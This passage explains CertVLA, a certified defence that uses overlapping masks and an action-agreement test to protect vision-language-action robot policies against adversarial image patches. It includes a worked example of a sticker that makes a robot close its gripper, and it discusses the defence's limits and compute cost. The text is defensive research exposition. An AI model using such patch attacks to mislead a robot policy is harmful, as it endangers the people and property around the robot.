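Each of these defences could fail against a patch that nobody has tried yet. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every patch up to a stated size. Earlier certificates mostly concern image labels, where a method can check whether predictions match exactly. Robot actions are continuous, so two good movements are rarely identical. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to robots by checking whether actions agree closely enough.

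Their method relies on a set of overlapping masks, chosen so that at least one of them completely covers any patch of the permitted size, wherever it is. The policy first predicts an action $A_i$ with mask $i$ over the picture. It then adds each mask $j$ in turn and predicts again, giving $A_{ij}$. The method accepts $A_i$ only if

$$\max_j \frac{d(A_{ij},A_i)}{Q_{ij}+\epsilon} \le \tau,$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two actions, $Q_{ij}$ is a typical difference for that pair of masks on clean images, $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $\tau$ is the tolerance.

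Suppose a sticker on the left makes the robot close its gripper. If the first mask covers the middle of the picture, the sticker is still visible and the policy predicts a closing gripper. Adding the mask on the left covers the sticker and changes the prediction, so the method rejects the action. If the first mask covers the sticker, further masks should change little, provided they don't hide the mug. Any action the method accepts has been compared with a prediction made with the sticker covered, so it must be close to one the policy would have predicted without the attack.

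This guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the whole defence, because the proof does not depend on the patch's pixels. It also holds whether the patch works through displacement, injection or corrupted features, because the mask that covers the patch removes it before the vision encoder can spread its effect. However, the patch must fit inside a square of the stated size in each defended camera view, and a sticker close to a wrist camera could easily be too large.

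The method guarantees that an accepted action is close to what the policy would do with part of a clean picture covered, which may still be wrong. To prove that the robot will finish its task, Lu, Peng and colleagues also assume, roughly, that acting on such masked predictions would be good enough. If no action passes, the method falls back on the one with the smallest recorded disagreement, and the guarantee lapses for the whole episode. The team sets the tolerance $\tau$ from clean episodes to limit how often this happens when there is no attack, assuming that new episodes resemble the old ones. A higher $\tau$ rejects fewer clean episodes but lets accepted actions differ more from the attack-free ones.

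Checking every pair of masks also requires running the policy many times. With nine masks, each decision needs about 10 runs if the first candidate passes and up to about 90 if none does. OpenVLA took 265 milliseconds per decision in tests by Zhu and colleagues, so doing these runs one after another would take about 3 to 24 seconds. Dropping each candidate as soon as it fails reduces the total. Policies such as π0, which plan several movements at once, would also need the check less often.
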